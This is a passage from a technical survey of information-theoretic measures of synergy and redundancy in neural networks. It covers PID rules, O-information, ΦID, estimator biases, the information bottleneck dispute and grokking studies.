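For AND, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. The output is always 0 when $X_1$ is 0, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when $X_1$ is 1. Knowing $X_1$ therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so $I(X_1;Y)$ is 0.311 bits. The same is true of $X_2$, and knowing both inputs removes all 0.811 bits. Under the MMI rule, 0.311 bits are redundant and the other 0.5 bits are synergistic. Any other rule that keeps all four parts non-negative gives at least 0.189 bits of synergy.

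Two independent inputs can provide the same information about the output, since a 0 on either one is enough to show that the output is 0. Researchers call this mechanistic redundancy because it comes from the rule linking the sources to the target. Source redundancy comes from correlation between the sources, as in COPY.

### When independent bits look redundant

Suppose one head records whether a text is in English or French, another records whether its subject is singular or plural, and the two properties are independent. If the target is the pair of properties, each head provides 1 bit and both together provide 2. The MMI rule assigns 1 bit to redundancy, none to unique information and 1 bit to synergy, although it seems natural to say that each head has 1 bit of unique information.

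The error arises because MMI compares only how much information the sources provide, regardless of whether it is the same information. The false redundancy creates an equal amount of false synergy, so a researcher using MMI could report emergence in two components that do not interact.

Williams and Beer's original measure, $I_{\min}$, has the same problem. It finds the least informative source separately for each value of the target, then averages:

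$$I_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(Y=y;X_i)$$

Here $I(Y=y;X_i)$ is how much source $i$ reduces the surprise of outcome $y$ on average. The example of the two heads has four equally likely outcomes. Each source alone raises the probability of the actual outcome from 1/4 to 1/2, which is 1 bit of information, so $I_{\min}$ also counts 1 bit as redundant.

Some researchers don't consider this answer wrong. If we relabel the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 as A, B, C and D, then a first bit of 0 rules out C and D, and a second bit of 0 rules out B and D. Both rule out D, so they seem to share some information. Liardi and colleagues explain that the case for zero redundancy depends on treating the target as two separate bits, while ordinary information measures ignore how outcomes are labelled.

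### A rival measure based on unique information

The best-known measure that gives zero redundancy in this example is BROJA, named after its inventors' initials. It starts from unique information, which Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, write as

$$\mathrm{Un}_1 = \min_{Q\in\Delta} I_Q(X_1;Y\mid X_2)$$

The set $\Delta$ contains every joint distribution in which each source, taken separately, has the same relationship to the target as it does in the real data. BROJA finds the distribution in this set where $X_1$ adds the least information about the target beyond what $X_2$ provides. The amount $X_1$ adds in that distribution is its unique information.

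When the target consists of the two source bits, knowing it fixes both sources, so no other distribution is possible. $X_1$ adds 1 bit of information about the target to what $X_2$ provides. BROJA therefore gives each source 1 bit of unique information, with no redundancy or synergy.

An example from Williams and Beer's paper shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Imagine two lamps that are never on together. Both are off, only the first is on, or only the second is on, each a third of the time. The target is which of these three states has occurred. Each lamp provides 0.918 bits about it, and the two together provide 1.585. The three rules divide this information as follows:

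| Rule | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 |
| $I_{\min}$ | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| BROJA | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0 |

Redundancy exceeds synergy by 0.252 bits under all three rules, as it must, but only some of the rules give any synergy. Anyone claiming that two parts of a network are synergistic therefore needs to specify the rule, unless synergy exceeds redundancy, in which case every non-negative rule gives some synergy.

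According to Liardi and colleagues, some argue that BROJA overestimates redundancy because it allows correlations between the sources that are absent from the real data. It also gives a full decomposition only for two sources. MMI is popular partly because it agrees with both $I_{\min}$ and BROJA when two sources and a single-number target jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. This agreement is little reason to trust MMI for neural activity that is far from Gaussian.

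### Properties that cannot all hold

Liardi and colleagues checked 19 redundancy measures against 20 properties that researchers have proposed. BROJA satisfied the most, with 16. Some combinations of the properties are impossible to satisfy.

One such conflict involves the identity property, which requires the sources' redundancy to equal the mutual information between them when the target is a copy of the sources. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, with three or more sources, no measure can satisfy both this property and Williams and Beer's basic axioms while keeping every part non-negative.

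The conflict appears if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent bits, $X_3$ is their XOR, and the target is all three:

1. The target contains 2 bits, because any two of the variables determine the third.
2. Any two single sources are independent, so by the identity property they share nothing.
3. $X_2$ and $X_3$ together determine $X_1$. By the same property, $X_1$ shares 1 bit with that pair.
4. For the same reason, $X_2$ shares 1 bit with the pair $X_1, X_3$, and $X_3$ shares 1 bit with the pair $X_1, X_2$.

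PID counts these as three separate parts, which add up to 3 bits. Since the total information is only 2 bits, at least one other part must be negative.

Another conflict involves the chain rule, by which information about a two-digit answer equals the information about its first digit plus the information about its second digit once the first is known. Liardi and colleagues prove that adding up redundancy in the same way is incompatible with Williams and Beer's basic axioms, even for two sources. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that it is also incompatible with non-negative parts and a measure that ignores how outcomes are labelled. A different chain rule would let researchers learn the sources one at a time and add up the parts that each new source makes available. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) proves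 that this rule, too, requires negative parts.

Some researchers accept negative parts. Their measures start from individual observations, and a single observation can be misleading. In the AND system, suppose the inputs are 1 and 0, so the output is 0. Seeing only the first input lowers the probability of that output from 75% to 50%, so the observation provides −0.585 bits of information about it. Several such measures allow negative values even after averaging over all observations, and adding another source can then increase redundancy.

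Researchers therefore cannot choose a measure on mathematical grounds alone. They can limit the effect of this choice by fixing the measure before looking at the results, repeating the analysis with a second measure, and reporting $\mathrm{Syn}-\mathrm{Red}$, which is the same under every measure.

### More than two sources

With three sources, information may be available either from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ and $X_3$ together, and PID needs a separate term for it. The number of terms grows very quickly:

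| Sources | Terms |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |

With eight sources, there are more than $5\times10^{22}$ terms. Riedl and Rosas consider a full decomposition intractable for six or more sources and describe four ways round the problem:

- Calculate only the terms of interest. *The Fast Möbius Transform* (2024) provides an algebraic method that can help with this.
- Use a simpler decomposition, in which the number of terms grows in proportion to the number of sources.
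- Decompose small groups, such as all triplets, and combine the results.
- Calculate a single summary of the whole system, such as the O-information.

Analyzing small groups of sources can miss effects that appear only in larger groups. When the target is the parity of three independent bits, a PID of each pair of sources finds no synergy, even though all three together provide 1 bit. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for methods that score each pair of inputs with a single signed number. On the parity task, some of these methods give every pair a score of zero. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs, giving scores of 1/4 or −1/4 even though no pair has an effect by itself.

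Treating two of the bits as a single source would recover the missing synergy. In general, however, it may not be obvious which parts to combine. Twenty attention heads, for example, can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways.

### O-information

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed the O-information as a summary for a whole group of variables. It doesn't require anyone to choose a target:

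$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\ldots,X_n) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(X_j)-H(X_{-j})\big]$$

Here $H(X_{-j})$ is the joint entropy of all the variables except $X_j$. A positive value means redundancy dominates, and a negative value means synergy dominates. The formula needs only $2n+1$ entropies, although these can be hard to estimate from data.

For the XOR triple $(X_1,X_2,Y)$, the joint entropy is 2 bits, because any two variables determine the third. Each variable alone has an entropy of 1 bit, and each pair has an entropy of 2. The O-information is

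$$\Omega = 2 + 3(1-2) = -1 \text{ bit}$$

For three copies of a fair bit, the joint entropy is 1 bit, and so is the entropy of every single variable and every pair:

$$\Omega = 1 + 3(1-1) = +1 \text{ bit}$$

With three variables, the O-information equals redundancy minus synergy, whichever variable is the target and whichever redundancy measure is used. For the AND system, it is −0.189 bits.

Interaction information, an older measure, has the same magnitude as the O-information for three variables, but it can fail to distinguish synergy from redundancy in larger groups. Williams and Beer calculated it for a system of three independent bits and their parity, and for four copies of one bit. It was +1 bit for both, even though the first system is purely synergistic and the second purely redundant. The O-information distinguishes them, with values of −2 and +2 bits.

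The O-information is a net balance of redundancy and synergy, so it can be zero when both are present. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be independent fair bits, and consider the three variables $(A,B)$, $(A,C)$ and $(A,\,B\oplus C)$, where $\oplus$ means XOR. Their first bits are three copies of $A$, which contribute +1. Their second bits form an XOR triple, which contributes −1. The total is zero, the same as for three independent variables.

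*Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) gives the same warning about values near zero. A positive value doesn't rule out synergy either, since redundancy may be larger. If redundancy and synergy grow by the same amount during training, the O-information curve stays flat.

It also helps to report the total correlation, the sum of the variables' individual entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero for three unrelated variables and 3 bits for the mixed system above. But it doesn't fully resolve the ambiguity, because two identical bits and an unrelated third have a total correlation of 1 bit and an O-information of zero, without any three-way effect.

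### Robust redundancy and fragile synergy

Redundant information survives the loss of a source. In COPY, removing either input loses nothing. In XOR, removing either one loses everything.

Noise has a similar effect. Suppose each input is flipped independently 10% of the time, while the target stays the same. In COPY, the two noisy inputs together still provide 0.74 of the original 1 bit. In XOR, they provide only 0.32 bits, because a single flip reverses the answer.

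Redundancy can hide a head's contribution when researchers ablate it, while ablating either of two synergistic heads may remove the whole capability. Adding up the damage from the two ablations would then count the same information twice.

Riedl and Rosas argue that synergy makes up for its fragility by letting a system represent more with the same number of parts, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly as parts are added. Twenty bits have more than a million different parities, any of which could represent a useful property, but these parities are not independent, and together they can never carry more than 20 bits of information. Riedl and Rosas also cite work in which noise strengthened higher-order structure, so synergy is not always fragile.

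### Decomposing both the present and the future

PID allows several sources but only one target. This limits its use for a system that changes over time, because the system's future state also has several parts. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) extends PID to several targets. The extended method, ΦID, divides the information that a system's present state carries about its next state, $I(X_t;X_{t+1})$.

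With two parts, information can be redundant, unique to the first part, unique to the second, or synergistic. The same four possibilities apply at the next step, so there are $4\times4=16$ terms. Mediano and colleagues group them into six kinds:

| Now | Next: redundant | Next: unique to first | Next: unique to second | Next: synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Storage | Erasure | Erasure | Upward causation |
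| Unique to first | Copy | Storage | Transfer | Upward causation |
| Unique to second | Copy | Transfer | Storage | Upward causation |
| Synergistic | Downward causation | Downward causation | Downward causation | Storage |

Despite two of these names, the terms measure statistical dependence and do not by themselves establish a cause.

Three simple systems show what the extra terms add. In each, both parts hold a random bit:

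- **Transfer.** The second part takes the first part's old bit, and the first gets a new random bit. The only non-zero term is $\mathrm{Un}_1\to\mathrm{Un}_2$.
- **XOR.** The first part becomes the XOR of both old bits, and the second gets a new random bit. The only non-zero term is $\mathrm{Syn}\to\mathrm{Un}_1$.
- **Preserved parity.** Both bits change at random, but their parity stays the same, so 00 becomes 00 or 11, and 01 becomes 01 or 10. The only non-zero term is $\mathrm{Syn}\to\mathrm{Syn}$.

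In all three systems, the whole carries 1 bit of information about its future, and neither part carries any about its own. An older measure takes the information the whole carries about its future and subtracts the information each part carries about its own. It equals 1 bit in all three systems, so it doesn't distinguish them.

Researchers measure persistent synergy with $\mathrm{Syn}\to\mathrm{Syn}$ and persistent redundancy with $\mathrm{Red}\to\mathrm{Red}$. For example, if two parts hold the same random bit and both keep it, $\mathrm{Red}\to\mathrm{Red}$ is 1 bit. The older measure gives −1 in this case because it subtracts the shared bit twice.

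Riedl and Rosas describe an application of ΦID to language models in which the two parts are attention heads and each time step is one token. "Persistent" information is therefore information that persists across successive tokens in a text. To study development during training, researchers would have to repeat the calculation at different checkpoints.

ΦID requires another choice of rule. Ordinary mutual information and PID give only 15 equations for its 16 terms, so researchers must define double redundancy, the information that both parts carry now and both will carry next. The MMI version defines it as the smallest of the four mutual informations between one part now and one part at the next step.

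This choice can produce large false synergies. Suppose two independent bits each stay the same for ever. Each part stores 1 bit and they never interact, so one would expect two unique storage terms of 1 bit each and zeros elsewhere. The MMI rule gives:

| Terms | Value of each |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Syn}\to\mathrm{Syn}$ | 2 |
| $\mathrm{Un}_1\to\mathrm{Un}_1$, $\mathrm{Un}_2\to\mathrm{Un}_2$ | 1 |
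| $\mathrm{Red}\to\mathrm{Syn}$, $\mathrm{Syn}\to\mathrm{Red}$ | 1 |
| $\mathrm{Un}_1\to\mathrm{Syn}$, $\mathrm{Un}_2\to\mathrm{Syn}$, $\mathrm{Syn}\to\mathrm{Un}_1$, $\mathrm{Syn}\to\mathrm{Un}_2$ | −1 |
| The other seven | 0 |

The terms add up to the correct total of 2 bits, but the persistent synergy alone is also 2 bits. High persistent synergy under MMI is therefore weak evidence that two heads work together. A researcher should also check how much of it remains under another redundancy measure, and how much the same calculation gives for parts known to be independent.

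## Estimating information inside a real network

The coins, lamps and parities used to explain the measures had known probabilities. In a real network, researchers have to estimate the probabilities from recorded activity, and the estimation method can create a pattern that looks like a discovery about learning. The best-known example is a dispute over whether networks compress their input as they train.

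### The information bottleneck dispute

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, followed each layer of a small network using two numbers. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the correct label and $T$ the layer's activity, $I(X;T)$ is how much the activity reveals about the input, and $I(T;Y)$ is how much it reveals about the label. Their theory, the information bottleneck, holds that a good representation keeps what predicts the label and discards the rest. It minimises

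$$I(X;T) - \beta\,I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much predicting the label is worth.

The network received 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 possible input patterns. Its neurons used tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate how much information each layer held about the input and the label, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as identical. They repeated the experiment from 50 random starting points. At first the layers gained information about the label, and then, for most of training, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression phase to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, and believed that it largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting.

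Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the compression with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, $I(X;T)$ rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. With a different estimator, they saw the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits. Training on the full dataset at every step, which removes the batch noise, produced about as much compression. They also found that a network could compress or generalise without doing the other.

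They explained the effect of tanh with a single neuron, $h = \tanh(wX)$, whose input follows a bell curve. A version with only four equal bins shows the same effect:

| Weight $w$ | Inputs that land in the two middle bins | Binned information about the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 1.00 bits |
| 0.8 | 51% | 2.00 bits |
| 3 | 15% | 1.60 bits |
| 10 | 4% | 1.26 bits |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.04 bits |

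With a small weight, every output is close to zero. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over all four bins and then pile up near −1 and 1. If the weight grows during training, the estimate rises and then falls, although anyone who knew $h$ exactly could recover $X$ at every stage. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading over more bins and the estimate keeps rising.

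### Why the true value is infinite or constant

A network without internal noise always gives the same activity for the same input. If the input is continuous and the activity varies continuously with it, the activity can carry unlimited detail in its decimal places, and $I(X;T)$ is infinite. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, it cannot exceed 12 bits. But as long as each input produces different activity, knowing the activity leaves no uncertainty about the input:

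$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X\mid T) = 12 - 0 = 12 \text{ bits}$$

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this holds for almost every setting of the weights, even in a layer of two neurons, if the neurons use a strictly increasing function such as tanh. (ReLU can lose information because it sends many different inputs to zero.) The fluctuations in the binned estimates therefore could not have been changes in the true mutual information. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves approached the constant.

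They obtained a meaningful finite value by making noise part of the network. Each hidden neuron adds a small random number to its output, during both training and testing. In a digit classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the number of errors only from 50 to 51, while 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. With this noise, $I(X;T)$ reflects how many inputs remain distinguishable. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, three of which share a label. If all four produce clearly different activity, the layer carries 2 bits about the input. If training makes the activity for the three same-label inputs so similar that the noise hides the differences, the layer carries only 0.81 bits.

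Some of Goldfeld and colleagues' noisy networks compressed, and their information about the input fell when inputs of the same class clustered together. Binned information measures the same clustering in networks without noise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had therefore observed a real change in the geometry of the representation, but their networks had not lost information about the input. Goldfeld and colleagues also found evidence that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

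Researchers still disagree about when compression occurs. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) calls many earlier analyses unreliable, even on whether a compression phase exists. It studies neurons with only two possible values, which allows reliable estimates for some layers, and concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation. An experiment with noisy layers in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of fitting and compression phases seemed to vary between layers.

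*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that other researchers have found compression with ReLU when the input contains information that is irrelevant to the task. Saxe and colleagues also saw networks discard irrelevant information, but the networks did so while learning the relevant information, and their total information about the input could still rise. A claim that a network compresses is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task, the layer, and the noise or bins used in the estimate. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) gives a similar warning about the finite values in such plots.

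### Which parts to compare

Synergy and redundancy depend on how a researcher divides the network into parts, and Riedl and Rosas stress that the theory does not specify how to divide it. Treating each neuron as a part requires no grouping, but a layer may have thousands of neurons, and a feature can be spread over many of them.

In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) studied a hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons in a network that learned addition modulo 97. To make the calculation manageable, they grouped neurons with similar activity into ten clusters, then calculated the clusters' O-information, which measures the balance of redundancy and synergy among them. This grouping hides some redundancy inside the clusters, because similar neurons are often redundant with one another. If a researcher repeats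 the clustering at each checkpoint, a cluster may contain different neurons each time, so a change in synergy could come from the regrouping.

The architecture sets the boundaries of attention heads and experts (alternative MLPs that some models route each token between), and these boundaries stay the same throughout training. Researchers can also ablate a head or expert to check a result. However, one head may do several unrelated jobs or share a job with other heads.

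Whole layers are useful for studying how information passes through a network, but they are a poor choice for finding synergy. In a simple feed-forward network, the second layer's activity is a function of the first layer's, so it adds no information about a target beyond what the first layer provides. Its unique information and its synergy with the first layer must therefore both be zero under any non-negative PID, and any positive synergy in a binned estimate comes from the binning.

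### What to record

A head's output is a vector, often with 64 or more numbers. Recording all of them preserves the information but makes probabilities much harder to estimate. A common shortcut is to record only the vector's length, or norm, which gives one number per head and does not change when the representation is rotated. Researchers did this in the ΦID study of attention heads that Riedl and Rosas describe.

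But the norm discards the direction, which later layers may use. Suppose a head outputs $(1,0)$ after a singular noun and $(-1,0)$ after a plural one. Its output carries 1 bit about grammatical number, while its norm is always 1 and carries none. Synergy between norms therefore shows how strongly heads respond together, but may miss the information they pass to later layers. For questions about a known feature, measuring activity along that feature's direction is a good compromise.

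### What counts as a sample

Estimating a probability requires repeated observations, which can come from different inputs, successive tokens or successive checkpoints. They answer different questions:

| Samples | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Many inputs at one checkpoint | How do the parts share information about these inputs? | The answer depends on the choice of inputs |
| Successive tokens at one checkpoint | How does activity at one token predict activity at later ones? | Neighbouring tokens are not independent |
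| Successive checkpoints in one run | Which parts change together during training? | Parts with similar trends look related |

To study how synergy develops, researchers would normally estimate it from many inputs at each checkpoint and then plot the estimates over training. An estimate that uses the checkpoints themselves as samples instead reflects how heads change together over training. For example, if two heads' norms both grow steadily, they will be strongly correlated over 154 checkpoints, even if the heads respond independently to different inputs at every checkpoint.

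Successive tokens provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations. If values at adjacent tokens have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each additional token between them, an average over 10,000 tokens is only about as precise as one over 530 independent observations.

### Choosing a target

PID needs a target, usually the correct answer or the model's own output. Using the correct answer shows what information is available for the task, whether or not the model uses it. Using the model's output shows what the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, depends on. The O-information has no target, so it can detect synergy that has nothing to do with the task.

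Using the model's output as the target causes problems during training. An early checkpoint might give the same answer to every question, so its output has zero entropy and there is no information to divide into redundancy or synergy. As the answers become more varied, the number of bits of synergy can rise just because there is more information in total. Riedl and Rosas recommend dividing by the target's entropy or by the total information when comparing conditions. Using the correct answers to a fixed set of questions as the target avoids some of these problems, because their entropy is the same at every checkpoint.

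### Bins, Gaussian copulas and nearest neighbours

Binning can detect any kind of relationship, including XOR, if the bins are fine enough. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten bins per variable, three variables have 1,000 combinations and ten have 10 billion.

Very fine bins also bring back the problem of deterministic networks. Clauw and colleagues studied a network with only $97^2 = 9{,}409$ possible inputs. Suppose each of ten clusters had a slightly different value for every input, and the bins were fine enough to separate those values. Every entropy in the O-information formula, for one cluster or for several, would be $\log_2 9{,}409 = 13.2$ bits. The result would be $(10-2)\times13.2$, or about 106 bits of apparent redundancy, regardless of what the network had learned.

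Clauw and colleagues used a Gaussian copula instead. It ranks the values of each variable, replaces the ranks with values from a bell curve, and calculates the entropies from the correlations between variables. The method is fast, needs far fewer samples than binning, and can detect some synergy, such as when a target is the sum of two independent sources plus noise.

The copula method misses relationships that do not show up as correlations. Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ each follow a bell curve centered on zero. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and the magnitude of $Y$ is independent of both, but $Y$ is positive only when $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same sign. Any two of the variables are independent, so all the correlations are zero and the copula method gives an O-information of zero. The true value is −1 bit, as it is for XOR. ReLU neurons cause another difficulty, because many of their values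 may be exactly zero, and ranking cannot turn a large group of ties into a bell curve.

Nearest-neighbour methods use the distance from each sample to its closest neighbours to estimate how common that combination of values is. They need no fixed bins and can detect curved relationships, but in high dimensions even the nearest samples may be far apart. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) warns that binning, nearest-neighbour and kernel-density estimates (which blur each sample into a small cloud) are all highly sensitive to their settings and can be badly biased with limited data. If two estimators disagree, testing both on artificial data that resembles the network's activity may show which is wrong.

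### Why small samples create synergy

A small sample misses rare combinations of values, which makes a system look more predictable than it is. For a variable with $K$ possible values and $N$ samples, the estimated entropy is too low by about

$$\frac{K-1}{2N\ln 2}$$

bits. The error is much larger for a group of variables, because $K$ is then the number of possible combinations. The O-information adds and subtracts entropies with different errors, which do not cancel. For three independent variables with $K$ equally likely bins each, the formula gives a bias of about

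$$-\frac{(K-1)^3}{2N\ln 2}$$

With ten bins, this is −0.05 bits for 10,000 samples and −0.31 bits for 1,684. The true O-information is zero, so the negative values falsely indicate synergy.

*Bias in O-Information Estimation* (Gehlen, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the bias in simulations. With 1,684 samples and ten bins, independent variables had an average O-information of −0.38 bits. Correcting this with the approximation above, using the combinations that appeared in the data, still left −0.14 bits. With 10,000 samples and 50 bins, the average was −3.11 bits, closer to the most synergistic value possible (−5.64) than to the true value of zero. Three variables with 50 bins each have 125,000 possible combinations of values, so 10,000 samples can cover at most 8% of them.

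The bias also depends on how the variables are related. The estimate for three copies of one variable had almost no bias once there were more samples than bins, while a fully synergistic system looked less synergistic than it was. Subtracting the average for independent variables therefore doesn't give an accurate value for every system.

This bias can change between checkpoints. With the four bins used earlier, three unrelated tanh neurons each occupy two bins when their weights are 0.1 and four when their weights are 0.8. The approximate bias is proportional to $(2-1)^3 = 1$ in the first case and $(4-1)^3 = 27$ in the second, so the apparent synergy would grow 27-fold with the same number of samples, although the neurons remained unrelated. Choosing bins that each contain equally many samples prevents this change, but it also removes the difference between spread-out and saturated activity.

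### Searching for the most extreme group

At each stage of training, Clauw and colleagues searched all 1,013 groups of two or more of their ten clusters for the lowest and highest O-information. O-information is always zero for the 45 pairs, so only the other 968 groups can have a nonzero value.

The lowest of many estimates will usually be negative even if there is no synergy. If 968 estimates had independent, normally distributed errors around zero, the lowest would average about 3.2 standard deviations below zero. With a standard deviation of 0.02 bits, that would look like about 0.06 bits of synergy. The groups in a real search overlap, so their errors are not independent, but choosing the lowest estimate still exaggerates the synergy.

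Large groups also have an advantage because their O-information can take more extreme values. With $K$ bins per variable, the O-information of $n$ variables can range from $-(n-2)\log_2 K$ to $(n-2)\log_2 K$. With ten bins, that is ±3.3 bits for three variables and ±26.6 bits for ten. A growing "synergistic group" may therefore partly reflect this wider range.

Clauw and colleagues also rescaled synergy and redundancy to run from 0 to 1 in their plots. This makes the timing of peaks easier to compare, but a curve of pure noise would fill the same range. Readers need the original values in bits to judge whether a peak is large.

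A fairer procedure would choose the most synergistic group using half the inputs and measure its synergy on the other half. Following that same group through training would also show whether its synergy changed, whereas choosing again at each checkpoint might compare different groups.

### Checks before interpreting a curve

Riedl and Rosas recommend several checks, including tests on systems with known answers, comparisons with shuffled data, and a second redundancy measure. Together with an untrained network, regrouped parts and different sample sizes, these can expose most of the problems above:

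| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Run the whole analysis on COPY, XOR, AND and two independent bits | It does not recover the known redundancy, unique information and synergy |
| Shuffle each part's values separately across inputs | The shuffled data give values as extreme as the real data |
| Analyse networks with random weights | They show as much synergy as the trained network |
| Halve and double the number of samples | The estimate shrinks steadily as the sample grows |
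| Use another redundancy measure | The synergy disappears or the order of checkpoints changes |
| Change the clusters, or move from heads to experts | The peak moves to another stage of training or disappears |

The researcher has to repeat every step of the original analysis on each shuffled dataset. If they searched 968 groups in the real data, they should run the same search on each shuffled dataset and compare the most extreme real result with the most extreme shuffled ones. For successive tokens, Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffling whole blocks, which keeps most of the similarity between neighbouring tokens. Shuffling single tokens would remove that similarity and make the real data look more unusual than they are.

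A higher estimate on real data than on shuffled data shows only that the parts are related in some way, since shuffling removes pairwise relationships as well as synergy. To test for an effect beyond pairwise relationships, researchers could compare the real data with artificial data that has the same pairwise correlations and no other structure.

Measuring an untrained network can reveal synergy that comes from the architecture rather than from training. Gehlen and colleagues found a similar problem in medical data, where 18 of the 20 most synergistic triplets included a ratio. A ratio is by definition synergistic with the two quantities used to calculate it. In a network, softmax outputs always add up to one, so even before training, the last output can be calculated from the others.

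A second redundancy measure is a useful check only if it can give a different result from the first. MMI and $I_{\min}$ both give false synergy for two independent source bits, so comparing them would not reveal the error. BROJA avoids this error, so it is a better comparison for two sources.

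## Synergy and redundancy measured over training

Clauw and colleagues used the O-information to follow a small network through grokking, or delayed generalisation. As far as they knew, this was the first method to measure emergence during grokking without using knowledge of the task. They trained the network on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the possible sums and five seeds at each setting. They sorted its 250 hidden neurons into ten clusters and calculated the O-information for groups of clusters. They used the lowest value as their measure of synergy and the highest as their measure of redundancy.

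### Phases of grokking

With weak weight decay (0.1 in most of the paper, 0.01 in one place), training went through five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | None reported |
| Emergence | Rises quickly | Falls | The most synergistic group grows, and test loss peaks |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | The group shrinks, and test loss has a smaller peak |
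| Delayed emergence | Rises quickly | Rises quickly | The group grows again |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Test accuracy rises |

Clauw and colleagues think that the network first learns simple features separately, then combines them, and finally drops combinations it doesn't need. They suggest that the divergence phase occurs because weak weight decay makes a good solution hard to find. With a weight decay of 2.0, synergy peaked higher, decoupling followed immediately, and test accuracy rose sooner and more sharply.

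Synergy first rose while test loss was getting worse and was falling when test accuracy improved, so high synergy was not a sign that the network had already generalised. Measuring only the finished network would have missed the peak.

Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC also peaked before generalisation in their networks. They used a different architecture and modulus, so comparing the timing of the two peaks would require measuring both in the same runs.

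### Early peaks and isolated neurons

Clauw and colleagues also asked whether an early peak in synergy could predict grokking. Networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had this peak and later grokked, while those with a weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy and never grokked. They saw a similar contrast when they varied the size of the initial weights. They caution that confirming the pattern would take a wider variety of models and statistical tests.

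Strong weight decay makes it easy to predict, without measuring synergy, that a network will struggle to learn. In its standard form, the study's optimiser, AdamW, multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With the study's learning rate of 0.03, the factor is 0.997 for a weight decay of 0.1 and 0.94 for 2. For 10 it is 0.7, so each step removes 30% of every weight. For 50 it is −0.5, which halves every weight and reverses its sign. A harder test would be to use synergy to predict which of several runs with the same settings will grok first.

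Clauw and colleagues tested whether the synergistic neurons matter for generalisation by taking the most synergistic group from the emergence phase and training it alone, with all other neurons set to zero. With a weight decay of 2.0, this smaller network grokked in fewer epochs (passes through the training data) than the full one. For comparison, they also trained the neurons they had left out. The difference between the two groups was not large in the networks that went straight to the emergence phase, and they call the findings preliminary.

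The experiment is weak evidence that synergy in particular matters. A group of several clusters could contain most of the 250 neurons, and a group that large would probably learn about as well as the full network. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much the choice of group matters. Clauw and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied one simple architecture and task, that their clusters may not capture how the neurons are related, and that AdamW may have influenced the results.

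### O-information across training steps

*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking* (Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues, 2025) studies a tensor network, a classifier that uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer. It computes a score for each class by multiplying together a chain of small arrays, one for each input. Training updates the arrays in order along the chain and then back, and each round trip is called a sweep.

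Pomarico and colleagues trained one classifier to distinguish dresses, sneakers and bags in tiny images, and another to distinguish cropland, olive trees and grapevines in satellite data. In both, the O-information of the three class scores was negative at first, meaning that synergy outweighed redundancy. For the clothing images, it jumped above zero around sweep 8 or 9, when test accuracy improved. For the satellite data, it rose around sweep 46 but stayed negative, and the classifier overfitted. They conclude that redundancy among the scores is a sign of successful learning.

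This seems to agree with the rise in redundancy at the end of grokking in modular addition, but Clauw and colleagues compared hidden neurons across inputs, while Pomarico and colleagues compared output scores across training steps. Scores that merely follow the same trend during training will look redundant. For example, if three scores follow a joint Gaussian distribution and each pair has a correlation of 0.9 across training steps, their O-information is +1.0 bit.

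It is also doubtful that the clothing classifier grokked in the usual sense. Its training accuracy levelled off near 70%, so it never fitted its training examples closely, and its test accuracy on bags fell below 10%. In both tasks, the O-information had a small peak one sweep before the main change, so this early signal would not have distinguished the classifier that generalised from the one that overfitted.

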